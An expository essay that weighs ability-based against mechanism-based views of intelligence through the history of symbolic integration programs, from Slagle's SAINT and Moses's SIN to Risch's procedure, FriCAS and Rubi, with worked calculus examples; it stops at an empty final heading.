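# Does a symbolic integration program count as intelligent? Ability-based and mechanism-based views of intelligence

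## The question and the distinctions it needs

Symbolic integration is the task of finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula, rather than computing a number. James Slagle wrote the first program to do this at student level in 1961. Computer algebra systems, which manipulate mathematical formulas exactly (e.g. Mathematica, Maple and Maxima), now solve integrals that most people cannot, using rules that people wrote. Whether such a program is intelligent is an old question, and people who agree on every fact about the programs still answer it differently. This is partly because they mean different things by "intelligent", and partly because they disagree about whether the way a program gets its answers should count.

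### Why integration is hard

The derivative of a formula describes how fast its value changes. For example, the derivative of x² is 2x. Differentiation goes from a formula to its derivative, and integration goes from a derivative back to a formula.

A student asked to integrate 2x·cos(x²) may notice after a while that 2x is the derivative of x², the expression inside the cosine. This is a strong hint to use the chain rule, by which the derivative of one function inside another is the derivative of the outer function times the derivative of the inner one. The derivative of sin(x²) is therefore cos(x²) times 2x, which is the original formula. So the integral is sin(x²) plus any constant, since constants have derivative zero.

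Checking that answer took one step because differentiation has a recipe. Students learn rules for sums, products and quotients, along with the chain rule. The outermost operation in the formula determines which rule to apply next, and each rule leaves smaller pieces to differentiate, so the process always ends. Students learn no recipe for integration that always works. No general rule gives the integral of a product from the integrals of its factors. Instead, students learn techniques, such as substituting a new variable or breaking a fraction into simpler ones, and have to judge which to try. A bad choice can leave them with a worse integral than the one they had. Some integrals can't be written using the ordinary functions of school mathematics at all. If the 2x is removed from the example, leaving cos(x²), no formula built from those functions has it as a derivative.

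Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) discuss the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems in elementary logic, in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. They observe that the rules of any mathematical system or game are "permissive, not mandatory". A chess player who knows all the legal moves still has to find a good one.

### Ability and mechanism

On the ability-based view, a system's intelligence depends only on what it can do, whatever goes on inside it. A program that can integrate every function a good mathematician can would therefore be as intelligent at integration as the mathematician.

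On the mechanism-based view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. So two systems could give the same answer to every question they could be asked, even if only one of them was intelligent.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, hold a version of the ability-based view. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. By a disposition they mean a potential, such as the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Similarly, a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen. They attribute the disposition to the agent together with its surroundings, which include language and tools. They refuse to identify intelligence with a mechanism partly because people's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without making their intelligence differ.

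The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defends a weak version of the mechanism-based view, which he calls psychologism. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have quite different psychological machinery, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that. He claims only that at least one kind of process cannot produce intelligent behaviour, however good the behaviour looks. The point about differing brains is therefore a weak objection to Block's view, though it does count against tying intelligence to one particular mechanism.

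In *Intelligence as Computation*, the roboticist Oliver Brock (2024) makes a more ambitious mechanism-based proposal. He wants researchers to study the computations that generate intelligent behaviour instead of trying to characterise the behaviour itself, which can vary without limit as the environment varies. He defines intelligence as a subset of all possible computations, distinguished by certain principles. He suggests some candidates but concedes that the principles are still to be determined, so his account does not yet provide a test of whether an integration program is intelligent.

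The two views usually agree. On either view, a person who correctly works through a hard integral is behaving intelligently, and a program that prints formulas at random is not. The views disagree only when good performance comes from an unexpected process. Suppose two candidates hand in perfect calculus papers, but one worked the problems out while the other had memorised the answer to every question the examiners could have set. Someone who looks only at what the candidates can do on that examination has no reason to rank them differently, though most teachers would. An integration program is a less extreme case, since it produces the answers we expect from a person who reasons, but by steps that its programmers can read in its code.

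Defining intelligence by what a system can do does not always express the ability-based view. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later textbook chapter, Block writes that "what makes a system intelligent is what it can do", which seems to reverse his earlier position. But he means capacities to solve, decide and figure things out, and he points out that these are already mental descriptions. His sentence expresses the ability-based view if solving an integral means producing the right formula, but it also places a requirement on the process if solving means working the formula out. The ability-based view is a distinct position only when one describes abilities thinly, in terms of which answers a system gives to which questions.

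### Three senses of "intelligent"

When people ask whether an octopus or a machine is intelligent, they often want to know whether it has any thought or reason at all. Block uses the word in this sense, which he distinguishes from the comparative sense, in which one person is more intelligent than another. In his example, a man of very low ability but with a photographic memory wants to seem clever, so he memorizes remarks that brilliant philosophers have prepared for him. He is unintelligent compared with other people, but finding a way to get what he wants takes at least a little thought.

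People also call someone intelligent at a particular thing. Barack and Jaegle think that intelligence is always "task-particular". It comes in degrees, from dismal performance up to the best possible, but only for things that do the task at all. A rock, for example, doesn't play tennis, so it has no degree of intelligence at tennis.

A modern integration program is obviously intelligent in the sense of being good at one task, but calling it intelligent in this sense adds nothing to saying that it gets integrals right. Whether it is more intelligent than a second-year student is less clear. It is better at integrals but cannot plan a holiday, so the comparison needs a common scale, and Barack and Jaegle deny that there is one. The serious dispute is about thought or reason. Many arguments about these programs are unproductive because one side praises the performance while the other denies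 that any thinking produces it, and they may both be right.

### Understanding and consciousness

Understanding is grasping what one's symbols mean. A program that returns sin(x²) has used the letters "sin" correctly, but it is still an open question whether they stand for a function to the program or only to the person reading the screen.

In his textbook chapter, Block distinguishes intelligence from intentionality, the property of being about something, which is closely related to understanding. Words on a page are about things but have no intelligence. Conversely, he imagines particles in a swamp coming together by chance into an exact duplicate of your brain. If it were connected up and given an arithmetic problem, it would return an intelligent response. But nothing in its history has linked it to the world, so there is reason to deny that it is thinking about anything. On Block's account,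 intelligence depends on what a system could do, while intentionality depends partly on its past.

Someone who holds that thought requires understanding will reject this separation. On this view, a program must understand integrals before it can think about them, so the question of meaning has to come first. That is still a separate question, and evidence about how many integrals a program solves does not settle it.

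Consciousness is also different from intelligence. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. Having a toothache involves no problem solving, so a system can be conscious without exercising intelligence. Whether intelligence requires consciousness is disputed, but neither the ability-based view nor the mechanism-based view, as defined above, depends on the answer.

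### Five kinds of method

There are several quite different methods of getting an answer. Critics of integration programs often say that a computer succeeds by "brute force", and sometimes it does. Opening a locked safe can illustrate most of these methods.

A lookup table is a store of ready-made answers, such as the list of standard integrals at the back of a calculus textbook. Lookup finds an answer by matching the question to an entry. It is quick, but it can't answer a question that isn't in the table.

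Without the slip of paper, one can try every combination in turn. This is brute-force search, which means trying possibilities systematically with little or no guidance about which are promising. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) considers a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, and on average one would have to try half of them, or fifty billion billion. At one per second, that would take more than a trillion years. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, one can set the dials separately, at about fifty tries each, and open the safe after roughly five hundred. An eleventh dial would add about fifty tries for a burglar who can hear the clicks, but would multiply the work by a hundred for one who can't. This exponential growth in work as the task gets longer is called combinatorial explosion.

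The click is always reliable, but real problems seldom provide a cue like that. A burglar without clicks might try the owner's birthday first, then the children's birthdays. This is heuristic search, in which fallible rules guide the choice of what to try next. It may succeed on the third attempt, or it may fail entirely because the owner picked the number at random. The Logic Theorist worked this way. Newell and colleagues gave it 52 theorems from a classic logic text, and it proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. They estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised as an alternative would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in a few minutes. However, the program was not guaranteed to find a proof when one existed, and might give up.

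Rule application involves no search. Suppose a caretaker knows that the code for each locker is the locker's number written backwards. For locker 481, he dials 184 without looking up the code or trying alternatives, and his rule also covers lockers he has never opened. Differentiation, as students learn it, is rule application in this sense. Integration is only partly so, because the rules don't specify which of them to use.

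A decision procedure is a method that always ends with a correct answer, including the answer that no solution of the required kind exists. For example, someone with twenty keys and a locked door can try each key until one opens the door or all of them have failed, which shows that none fits. Trying birthdays as the code for a lock is not a decision procedure, because if they all fail, the person learns only that the code is not a birthday.

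The key ring also shows that these categories overlap, because trying all twenty keys is a brute-force search. It is a decision procedure too, because with finitely many keys it is guaranteed to end with an answer. A similar search for integrals has no such guarantee, because there are infinitely many formulas. A program could in principle write out every formula in order of length, differentiate each, and compare the result with the function to be integrated. Given cos(x²), it would run for ever without reporting that no such formula exists. A decision procedure for integration needs a mathematical reason for stopping, which speed alone cannot provide.

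Actual programs mix these methods. The Logic Theorist proved one theorem in about ten seconds when it had its earlier results in memory, but failed when it had only the axioms. When Newell and colleagues gave it the axioms and a single earlier theorem, it succeeded after fifteen minutes. Stored answers had replaced search, and it would be odd to classify the program as a lookup table or as a searcher from any one of those runs.

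### Mechanism as constituent and as evidence

Someone who holds the ability-based view also has reason to look inside a program, because its mechanism is evidence about its abilities. An ability extends to problems that nobody has set yet, and a test samples only a few. Suppose a program solves all hundred integrals on a test, and an inspector finds that it consists of a lookup table containing exactly those integrals. The inspector now has good reason to expect the program to fail on a new one.

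ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program that imitates a psychiatrist, is a real example. It picks out key words and swaps pronouns, turning "me" into "you". A version of it persuaded five of ten judges in a 1991 contest that it was human. Block reports that its pronoun rules failed on questions ending in a tag such as "aren't you?", and that one judge who typed such a question got a garbled reply. Anyone who had read the rules could have predicted this failure and produced it at will.

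On the mechanism-based view, facts about mechanism have another role, as part of what intelligence is. We can tell which role they play in an argument by holding ability fixed. Suppose two integration programs return the same result for every formula, including those nobody will ever type in. If someone who knows this still maintains that only one is intelligent because of how they work, they aren't using the mechanism as evidence about performance, since they already know the programs perform identically. Block's argument for the mechanism-based view, which uses an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by retrieving stored replies, has this form.

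Someone who thinks intelligence consists partly in having the right mechanism need not think that every internal difference matters. Block himself describes two multiplying programs that take and return ordinary decimal numbers. One works entirely in decimal, while the other converts to binary, multiplies, and converts back. They perform different computations, but it would be strange to call only one of them intelligent. Anyone who holds the mechanism-based view therefore needs to explain which differences count.

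The complaint that a program "only follows rules" or "only looks things up" can mean two things. It may be a prediction that the program will fail on unfamiliar integrals, which we can test by giving it some. Or it may mean that rule-following or lookup is the wrong sort of process to be intelligent. Correct answers cannot refute that claim, however many there are, and the person making it needs an argument about what intelligence is.

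## Search in the first integration program

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*, Slagle (1961) described a program called SAINT (Symbolic Automatic INTegrator). In a 1963 journal paper of the same title, he put its level at approximately that of a good college freshman and said that it used many of the methods students use. SAINT works much like a student who is stuck on an integral, who tries something, checks whether the result is any easier, and goes back if it isn't.

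### The rules

SAINT begins with a lookup table of 26 standard forms, which are integrals that a first-year student would know by heart. For example, the integral of 1/x is the logarithm of x. Each entry is a pattern, so a single entry for powers covers both x² and z³⁰.

If an integral matches none of the patterns, SAINT tries eight "algorithm-like" transformations, which are nearly always the right thing to do next. For instance, it takes a constant or a minus sign outside the integral, or splits a sum into separate integrals. If the integrand (the formula to be integrated) is a fraction whose numerator has a higher degree than its denominator, SAINT divides the numerator by the denominator. These steps are so safe that SAINT keeps only the new version of the problem.

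The remaining ten transformations are heuristic. Slagle calls a transformation heuristic when it is applicable and plausible but "there is a significant risk that it is not the appropriate next step". John Swartz, a programmer who rebuilt part of SAINT from the thesis in 1997, reproduces Slagle's list:

- rewrite trigonometric functions using only sines and cosines, only tangents and secants, or only cotangents and cosecants;
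- substitute a new variable for one of the six trigonometric functions;
- substitute a new variable for a subexpression whose derivative divides the integrand;
- integrate by parts, a technique for products that comes from the product rule;
- complete the square in a quadratic;
- multiply out products that contain sums;
- replace the variable in a quadratic such as 1 − x² with a sine, tangent or secant;
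- expand whole-number powers of sums;
- substitute a new variable for an exponential;
- substitute a new variable for the tangent of half the angle, which turns a fraction made of sines and cosines into a fraction made of polynomials.

Joel Moses, who wrote SAINT's successor at MIT, counts seventeen heuristics in his thesis, *Symbolic Integration* (1967). The two numbers match if each of the three rewritings in the first item and each of the six substitutions in the second counts as one heuristic.

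Most of these rules have a condition that limits when SAINT applies them. For the third rule, SAINT divides the integrand by the derivative of the subexpression and tries the substitution only if the result has fewer factors than the integrand. In 2x·cos(x²), the subexpression x² has derivative 2x. Dividing by 2x reduces the two factors to one, cos(x²), so SAINT makes the substitution. If the integrand is cos(x²) alone, the division adds a factor, so SAINT doesn't try the substitution. This test is roughly the hint that a student notices, written in a form that a machine can check. SAINT tries integration by parts only if it can integrate one of the two factors without any search.

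### The goal tree

SAINT treats each integral it has to solve as a goal. A transformation replaces a goal with one or more subgoals, and the goals form a tree with the original problem at the top.

The tree branches for two reasons. When SAINT splits a sum into three integrals, it has to solve all three, so the sum is an AND node. When two heuristic transformations apply to the same integral, SAINT only has to solve one of the resulting problems, so the integral is an OR node. SAINT has a choice only at OR nodes, so only there can it waste effort on a problem it didn't need to solve.

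The procedure is as follows:

1. SAINT compares each new goal with the standard forms and applies any algorithm-like transformations that fit. If this solves the goal, SAINT checks whether the original problem is now solved too.
2. If the goal is still unsolved, SAINT puts it on a waiting list.
3. SAINT takes the goal that looks easiest from the list and notes its general character, e.g. whether it is built from trigonometric functions or from exponentials. This rules out many of the heuristic transformations.
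4. SAINT applies the heuristic transformations that remain, and each subgoal they produce goes back to step 1.

Slagle defined the problem that "looks easiest" as the one with the smallest depth of function composition, meaning the fewest layers of operations applied to the variable. For example, x·e^(x²) has depth 3 because the square, the exponential, and the multiplication by x each add a layer. Length doesn't matter, so a sum of a hundred simple terms, which is tedious but not hard to integrate, has a small depth. In *Reasoning*, a lecture on SAINT from his artificial intelligence course at MIT, Winston says Slagle chose this measure after trying several others.

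SAINT compares the depth of every goal on its waiting list, including goals on branches it left earlier. It can therefore leave a branch where it is making progress because an older goal elsewhere in the tree is shallower.

### A worked example

Slagle's own example shows this happening. The problem is to integrate

x⁴ / (1 − x²)^(5/2).

It matches no standard form, and no algorithm-like transformation helps. But the denominator contains the quadratic 1 − x², which suggests a trigonometric substitution. SAINT sets y = arcsin x, so that x = sin y. Then 1 − x² becomes cos²y, the denominator becomes cos⁵y, and the change of variable contributes a factor of cos y. One cosine cancels, leaving

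sin⁴y / cos⁴y.

This is an OR node with three alternatives, which the lecture slides *The Spirit Of The Undertaking*, from another MIT course, set out side by side. SAINT can rewrite the integrand with tangents, which gives tan⁴y, or with cotangents, which gives 1/cot⁴y. It can also substitute z = tan(y/2), which gives

32z⁴ / ((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴).

The third alternative is clearly the worst, and its depth is greater than that of the other two. SAINT never works on it. It takes up tan⁴y and substitutes z = tan y, which gives z⁴/(1 + z²). The numerator has the higher degree, so SAINT divides:

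z⁴/(1 + z²) = z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²).

This is a sum of three terms, and SAINT had to integrate each one. It integrated the first two immediately, getting z³/3 and −z. The third was 1/(1 + z²). Most calculus students have memorised its integral, arctan z, but SAINT did not recognise it and put the term on the waiting list.

Here the depth measure misleads the program. The goal 1/(1 + z²) has depth 3, because it consists of a square, a sum and a reciprocal. The abandoned alternative 1/cot⁴y, which SAINT stores as a power of a cotangent, has depth 2. So SAINT leaves a problem that is one step from the end and goes back to the cotangents. Substituting u = cot y, it gets

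−1 / (u⁴(1 + u²)).

This new goal is harder for SAINT than the one it set aside. Moses reports that SAINT could not integrate the same fraction, without the minus sign, in another problem because it had no general method for fractions made of polynomials. The new goal is also deeper than 1/(1 + z²), so SAINT returns to the tangent version of the problem. It substitutes w = arctan z, which reduces the integrand to 1, and the integral is w.

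All that remains is to undo the substitutions. In terms of y, the answer is y + (tan³y)/3 − tan y, and since y = arcsin x, SAINT's result is

arcsin x + ⅓ tan³(arcsin x) − tan(arcsin x),

plus a constant. A person would probably tidy this up by writing tan(arcsin x) as x/√(1 − x²), but it is correct as it stands.

SAINT took eleven minutes and thirteen subgoals to solve the problem. Moses's figures suggest that the detour accounted for only about two of those minutes. He reports that after someone added one entry to SAINT's table, the program solved this problem in nine minutes, and two others also became faster. The entry was probably 1/(1 + z²), since all three problems lead to an integral of that kind. With that answer stored, SAINT would have finished right after the division and skipped the search, including the detour.

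SAINT must have spent most of the other nine minutes manipulating formulas, which was slow for reasons that have little to do with integration. Slagle explains in an MIT progress report that the program filled the machine's 32,768-word memory. This left no room for the compiler, which would have translated the program into fast machine code, so he had to run it through a much slower interpreter. Moses says people usually thought compiling made a program twenty to thirty times faster. Slagle also left out several heuristics that might have sped up the program, again for lack of space.

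### The experiment

Slagle tested SAINT on 86 problems. He chose 32 himself, and an assistant took the other 54 from MIT's freshman calculus finals. The assistant left out problems that needed partial fractions (breaking a fraction into simpler ones) because SAINT didn't have that technique, so the test was easier than the finals. The result is good evidence that SAINT could use the techniques it had been given, and somewhat weaker evidence that it would have done well on a whole final.

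SAINT solved all 32 of Slagle's problems and 52 of the 54 from the finals. The 52 took an average of 2.0 minutes each. The quickest problem of all was 1/x, which SAINT found in its table in 1.8 seconds, and the slowest took 18 minutes.

Randall Davis, who also taught artificial intelligence at MIT, reprints Slagle's averages in the slides for a lecture, *Problem Solving Strategies and Methods* (2019):

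| Problems solved | Subgoals | Unused subgoals | Level | Heuristic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by Slagle | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 52 from MIT finals | 4.7 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| All 84 | 5.3 | 1.25 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

An unused subgoal is one that SAINT generated but did not need for its solution. The level is the depth of the tree. Davis was unsure what "heuristic level" meant and wrote to Slagle, who replied that it is the largest number of heuristic transformations along any path through the finished solution.

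The figures in this section are Slagle's. Winston's lecture gives some different ones: 54 of 56 problems solved, 24 transformations (twelve safe and twelve heuristic), and a maximum depth of seven.

Both failures, x√(1 + x) and cos √x, came from the finals. Neither is especially hard. Substituting a new variable for the square root turns the first into a difference of two powers and the second into 2y·cos y, which can be integrated by parts. Moses notes that Slagle had suggested a substitution of this kind but hadn't implemented it. SAINT lacked the necessary rule, so searching for longer would not have solved either problem. The failures also show that SAINT is not a decision procedure, since both functions have elementary integrals.

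### How much SAINT searched

SAINT has a reputation for searching a lot. *The Spirit Of The Undertaking* contrasts SAINT's "lots of search and backtracking" with later programs, and attributes SAINT's power to methodical exploration of alternatives and "looking far, wide, and deep". On this description, success was "just a matter of trying enough alternatives". If that were right, "brute force" would be a slightly harsh but nearly accurate label.

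However, the same slides print Slagle's table, which shows that SAINT generated fewer than five subgoals per examination problem on average, and that fewer than one of these was unnecessary. An average of 0.8 unnecessary subgoals over 52 problems comes to about 42 in total, so SAINT must have generated none on some of the problems.

The heuristic level is a whole number for each problem, so an average of 0.8 means that it was zero for at least about a fifth of them. SAINT solved those problems without guessing, using only its table and its algorithm-like transformations. The rest typically needed one or two guesses on any path.

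Even the depth measure for choosing goals made little difference. Winston calls it "a choice that didn't actually matter", because the trees for freshman integrals are neither deep nor bushy. After a bad choice, the program generates a couple of useless subgoals, runs out of things to try there, and comes back. A program with a poor measure would probably get lost in chess or theorem proving, where there are many more bad choices to explore.

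SAINT's search trees were small because the conditions on its rules removed most alternatives before the program could generate them. Moses points out that as many as eleven of the seventeen heuristics could apply to a single integral. Eleven at each of three successive steps would have produced 1,331 goals at the bottom of the tree, and combinatorial explosion would have been a real problem on such a slow machine. But Davis puts the average number of rules applicable to an expression at about one. Slagle's first conclusion from his experiments was that pattern recognition is of fundamental importance, which fits these numbers much better than the idea that SAINT succeeded by trying many alternatives.

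SAINT did still search, and the cotangent detour was an unsuccessful search. Moses, who had every reason to look for SAINT's weaknesses, complains that it frequently explored several paths and sometimes tried transformations that a closer look at the integral would have ruled out. The results on Slagle's own 32 problems partly support his criticism. Nearly a third of the subgoals in those problems were unused, against about a sixth for the finals, so waste seems to grow as the problems get harder. SAINT might well have struggled with much harder integrals.

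SAINT sometimes took a wrong turn, but it did not try every possibility. It was too slow for brute-force search. On the examination problems, it produced a new subgoal about once every 25 seconds. A typical problem took two minutes, so SAINT considered about five subgoals, roughly as many as a student might write on one sheet of paper.

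## Analysis, rules and decision procedures in later integration programs

Six years after SAINT, Joel Moses completed SIN (Symbolic INtegrator), a program that solved the same problems with almost no search. Slagle had compared SAINT with a college freshman, but Moses wanted SIN to behave like an expert, who soon sees what kind of integral it is and then works it out. He therefore wrote a great deal of knowledge about integration into the program. Not everyone in AI approved of this. Moses mentions that Persson, who wrote a thesis on predicting sequences, seemed to feel that putting much knowledge of the subject into a program would be "cheating".

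### How SIN chooses a method

SIN has three stages, and an integral reaches a later stage only if the earlier ones haven't solved it.

The first stage splits sums into separate integrals, multiplies out small powers of sums, and then tries a method that Moses calls derivative-divides. This checks whether the integrand has the form

c · op(u) · u′,

where c is a constant, u is some expression, u′ is its derivative, and op comes from a short list of operations such as taking a sine, a logarithm or a power. In 2x·cos(x²), for example, u is x² and op is the cosine, so SIN looks up the integral of the cosine in a small table and puts x² into it. SAINT had a more powerful version of this rule but tried it much later in the process. SIN's version solved 45 of SAINT's 86 problems, in an average of 0.6 seconds. Moses thought that too few AI programs took advantage of quick methods like this, which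 dispose of a large share of the problems in many subjects.

The second stage has eleven specialised methods. A routine called FORM scans the integrand for a clue about which one is suitable. When it finds sin x, for instance, it calls the method for trigonometric functions, which checks whether it applies. That method rejects e^x·sin x because the exponential isn't trigonometric, and FORM can then look for another clue. But once a method accepts an integral, SIN is committed to that method. It usually replaces the integral with a single new one and keeps no alternatives to go back to. Given sin(e^x), SIN substitutes y for e^x, gets (sin y)/y, fails to integrate that, and gives up on the original problem.

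SIN does well on Slagle's own example, where SAINT took a detour through the cotangents. SIN makes the sine substitution and then the tangent substitution, with one subproblem at each step, and arrives at z⁴/(1 + z²). It passes this to a package for rational functions (quotients of polynomials), which other programmers had written for the MATHLAB system. The package returns z³/3 − z + arctan z. SAINT had no such package, and Moses blames this for much of its trial and error.

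The third stage contains general methods, including integration by parts, in which SIN tries different ways of splitting the integrand into two factors. Moses admits that SIN is "searching very blindly indeed" here, but only two of the 86 problems, x·cos x and cos √x, needed integration by parts.

SIN solved all 86 problems, including the two that SAINT had failed. It was often more than a hundred times faster than SAINT, going by Slagle's published times, but most of the gain came from compiling the program, which Slagle hadn't been able to do. Moses estimated that under the best conditions for SAINT, SIN would be only about three times as fast on average, because both programs spent most of their time on routine algebra such as simplifying formulas. Avoiding search therefore saved rather little time on these problems, as we might expect, since SAINT had searched so little.

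Moses suggests calling a program a "heuristic search program" only if it relies on searching among problems of the same kind as the original. This description fits SAINT, because its search tree consists of integrals, but not SIN, even though one of SIN's routines searches.

### ITALU and the difficulty of looking things up

Moses wrote a table-lookup program called ITALU, for "integral table look-up", as an experiment. He supposed that many people would think a lookup table was the easiest way to get an integration program, but he says he does not favour this approach. He concedes that printed tables had a great advantage over SIN because they contain reduction formulas. These formulas handle an exponent that is a letter, such as n, instead of a number by relating the integral for n to the integral for a smaller exponent.

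Looking up an integral also takes more work than looking up a word, because people can write the same formula in many ways. Suppose a table has an entry for quadratics, Ax² + Bx + C. The expression 3x² + 2x + 5 matches it term by term. But x² is a quadratic too, with B and C equal to zero, and so is 2x + x², whose terms are in a different order. The program also has to reject x² + x·sin x + 1, because B would have to be sin x, which is not a constant. Moses devotes a chapter to SCHATCHEN, his matching program for such cases. It treats missing terms as zero and missing factors as one, ignores the order of terms, and checks conditions on the coefficients. A program that looks up integrals therefore has to do some algebra first, unlike one that matches questions letter by letter.

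### Liouville's theorem and Risch's procedure

The most unusual method in SIN's third stage guesses the answer. Moses calls it Edge, for "educated guess". It picks out the most distinctive factor of the integrand, guesses the general form of the integral, and works out the details by differentiating. For x·e^x, Edge guesses

a·e^x + b,

where a and b are unknown functions. The derivative of this is a·e^x + a′·e^x + b′, which has to equal x·e^x. Edge sets a = x so that the first term matches. Then a′ = 1, so b′ must be −e^x to cancel the second term, and b is −e^x as well. The integral is x·e^x − e^x.

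The guess is reasonable because of a theorem that Joseph Liouville proved in the nineteenth century. An elementary function is one that we can build from x and constants using arithmetic, powers and roots, exponentials, logarithms, and the trigonometric functions and their inverses. Liouville's theorem says that if an elementary function f has an elementary integral at all, the integral has the form

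v + c₁·log u₁ + … + cₙ·log uₙ.

Here the c's are constants, and v and the u's use only functions that already occur in f, combined by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. (The constants may be complex numbers. This is how the theorem covers arctangents, which we can write as complex logarithms.)

The idea behind the theorem is that differentiation can't remove most functions. The derivative of an exponential still contains the exponential, so if the integral contained an exponential that wasn't in f, its derivative would contain it too and couldn't equal f. A logarithm can disappear, as when log x becomes 1/x, but only if it is multiplied by a constant, so new logarithms appear in the formula only with constant coefficients.

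Liouville's theorem gives the form the answer must take, but not a way to find v and the u's. Robert Risch worked out a general procedure for finding them in the late 1960s. Roughly, it treats the outermost exponential or logarithm in the integrand as a variable, t, so that the integrand becomes a rational function of t. The theorem gives the form of the answer in terms of t, and comparing the coefficients of each power of t gives equations for the unknown parts. Those equations no longer contain t, so solving them is a similar problem with one fewer exponential or logarithm. The procedure repeats until only rational functions of x are left, and these always have elementary integrals. If some equation along the way has no solution, the original function has no elementary integral. Roots are much harder to handle, but Risch's approach extends to them.

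### Proving that an integral doesn't exist

SIN already contained a decision procedure for one important case, a rational function multiplied by e^P, where P is a polynomial. The best-known example, e^(x²), looks simple, but a short proof shows that it has no elementary integral.

Suppose that e^(x²) does have an elementary integral. By Liouville's theory, the integral must be v·e^(x²) for some rational function v. Its derivative is (v′ + 2xv)·e^(x²), and this has to equal e^(x²). Therefore

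v′ + 2xv = 1.

No rational function v satisfies this equation. Suppose first that v, in lowest terms, has a denominator that is zero at some number a, possibly complex. Near a, v grows like 1/(x − a)^m for some whole number m ≥ 1. Differentiating raises the power by one, so v′ grows like 1/(x − a)^(m+1). The term 2xv grows no faster than 1/(x − a)^m, so it can't cancel v′. The left side is then infinite at a, but the right side is 1, which is a contradiction.

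So v has to be a polynomial. It isn't zero, because then the left side would be 0. If its degree is n, then 2xv has degree n + 1, and the degree of v′ is too small to cancel the leading term. The left side therefore has degree at least 1, but the right side is the constant 1, which has degree 0. No such v exists, so e^(x²) has no elementary integral.

A small change makes the problem solvable. For (1 + 2x²)·e^(x²), the equation is v′ + 2xv = 1 + 2x², and v = x satisfies it, so the integral is x·e^(x²). SIN finds v by matching the highest power first, subtracting what that accounts for, and repeating with whatever is left. The degree falls each time, so the process has to end. If nothing is left over, SIN has the integral, and if something is left over, there is no elementary integral. One of Moses's examples is

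(2x⁶ + 5x⁴ + x³ + 4x² + 1)/(x² + 1)² · e^(x²),

whose integral simplifies to (x + 1/(2(x² + 1)))·e^(x²). Few people would guess that.

SAINT stopped working on e^(x²) after about a minute because no transformations applied. This failure did not prove that e^(x²) has no elementary integral, since SAINT also failed on cos √x, which has one. SIN's negative answer for e^(x²) is supported by a proof.

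SIN had a second procedure of this sort, for products x^r·(A + B·x^q)^p, where r, q and p are fractions or whole numbers and A and B are nonzero. The Russian mathematician Chebyshev had proved that these have elementary integrals only if p, (r + 1)/q, or their sum is a whole number. √(1 + x⁴) has no elementary integral, because the three numbers are 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Slagle's x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) does have one, because the sum is zero.

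But most of SIN's failures come with no such guarantee, and its first stage could keep its procedures from working. If someone enters (1 + 2x²)·e^(x²) in expanded form, as e^(x²) + 2x²·e^(x²), SIN splits the sum and tries to integrate each term separately. Neither term has an elementary integral, although the sum does. Moses knew about the problem and had thought of a remedy, but he hadn't implemented it.

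### Limits of decision procedures

Risch's procedure has to determine whether certain expressions are zero. This is easy for 2 − 2 and harder for sin²x + cos²x − 1, which is also zero. Daniel Richardson proved that for a broad enough class of expressions, no program can do this in every case.

Richardson showed that no program can decide in general whether an expression is zero everywhere, and this also limits integration programs. Suppose an expression E is either zero everywhere or equal to 1 on some interval. If E is zero everywhere, then E·e^(x²) is also zero and has an elementary integral. Otherwise E·e^(x²) has no elementary integral, because it equals e^(x²) on that interval. A program that could decide every integration problem could therefore decide whether E is zero, which Richardson's result rules out. As Moses points out, decision procedures are still possible for many narrower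 classes of integrals. Risch's procedure is a decision procedure in the strict sense only where the program can determine whether the expressions involved are zero.

Another obstacle, Moses warns, is that many decision procedures in algebra seem inherently prone to an explosion in the amount of computation. He would prefer a program to try those procedures last.

Programmers have also found Risch's full procedure very hard to implement. FriCAS, a free computer algebra system, has one of the more thorough versions. Nasser Abbasi, who runs independent tests of integration software, lists its error messages in *fyi. independent CAS integration tests, summer 2023 edition now online* (Abbasi, 2023). Several read "implementation incomplete", followed by the case that the programmers had left out. Errors of all kinds stopped FriCAS on 2,017 of 85,963 integrals. It has also given wrong answers. An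 earlier version returned zero as the integral of x/√(1 − x³), which is wrong because the derivative of zero is zero. The procedure's mathematical guarantee applies to a program only if the programmers have implemented the whole procedure correctly.

### Rubi

Albert Rich took almost the opposite approach. Around 2007, he began writing Rubi (short for "rule-based integrator"), which he worked on largely alone until his death in 2023. According to its website, Rubi has over 6,700 integration rules, organized as a decision tree based on the form of the integrand. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, like a key for identifying plants.

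This is a better description of how Rich organised the rules than of how the software runs. Norman and Jeffrey's *Software for indefinite integration* describes the existing versions as a large set of rewriting rules, from which Mathematica's pattern matcher finds one that fits. Rich planned to turn the rules into an actual decision tree, essentially a large set of nested "if" statements, but he didn't finish.

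Each of Rubi's rules has a pattern, a replacement, and usually some conditions. The first rule applies to integrands of the form u·(a + b·xⁿ)^p and replaces them with u·(b·xⁿ)^p if a is zero. This is useful because a might be a long expression that happens to equal zero. Rubi applies a rule that fits, then applies another that fits the result, and continues until no integral is left. Unlike SAINT, it doesn't build a tree of alternative problems. It isn't a decision procedure either, because some integrals send it into a loop.

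Rubi does some search inside its pattern matching. Norman and Jeffrey learned how much when they tried to make the rules work without Mathematica. A pattern for a quadratic with three terms has to allow its terms in any of six orders. Other patterns let a coefficient or an exponent be missing, as SCHATCHEN did. When they tried writing out every case, a single rule could turn into more than a thousand. So a program may need to try many possibilities just to recognise that a rule applies, even if it never tries a wrong method of integration.

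### What Mathematica and Maple combine

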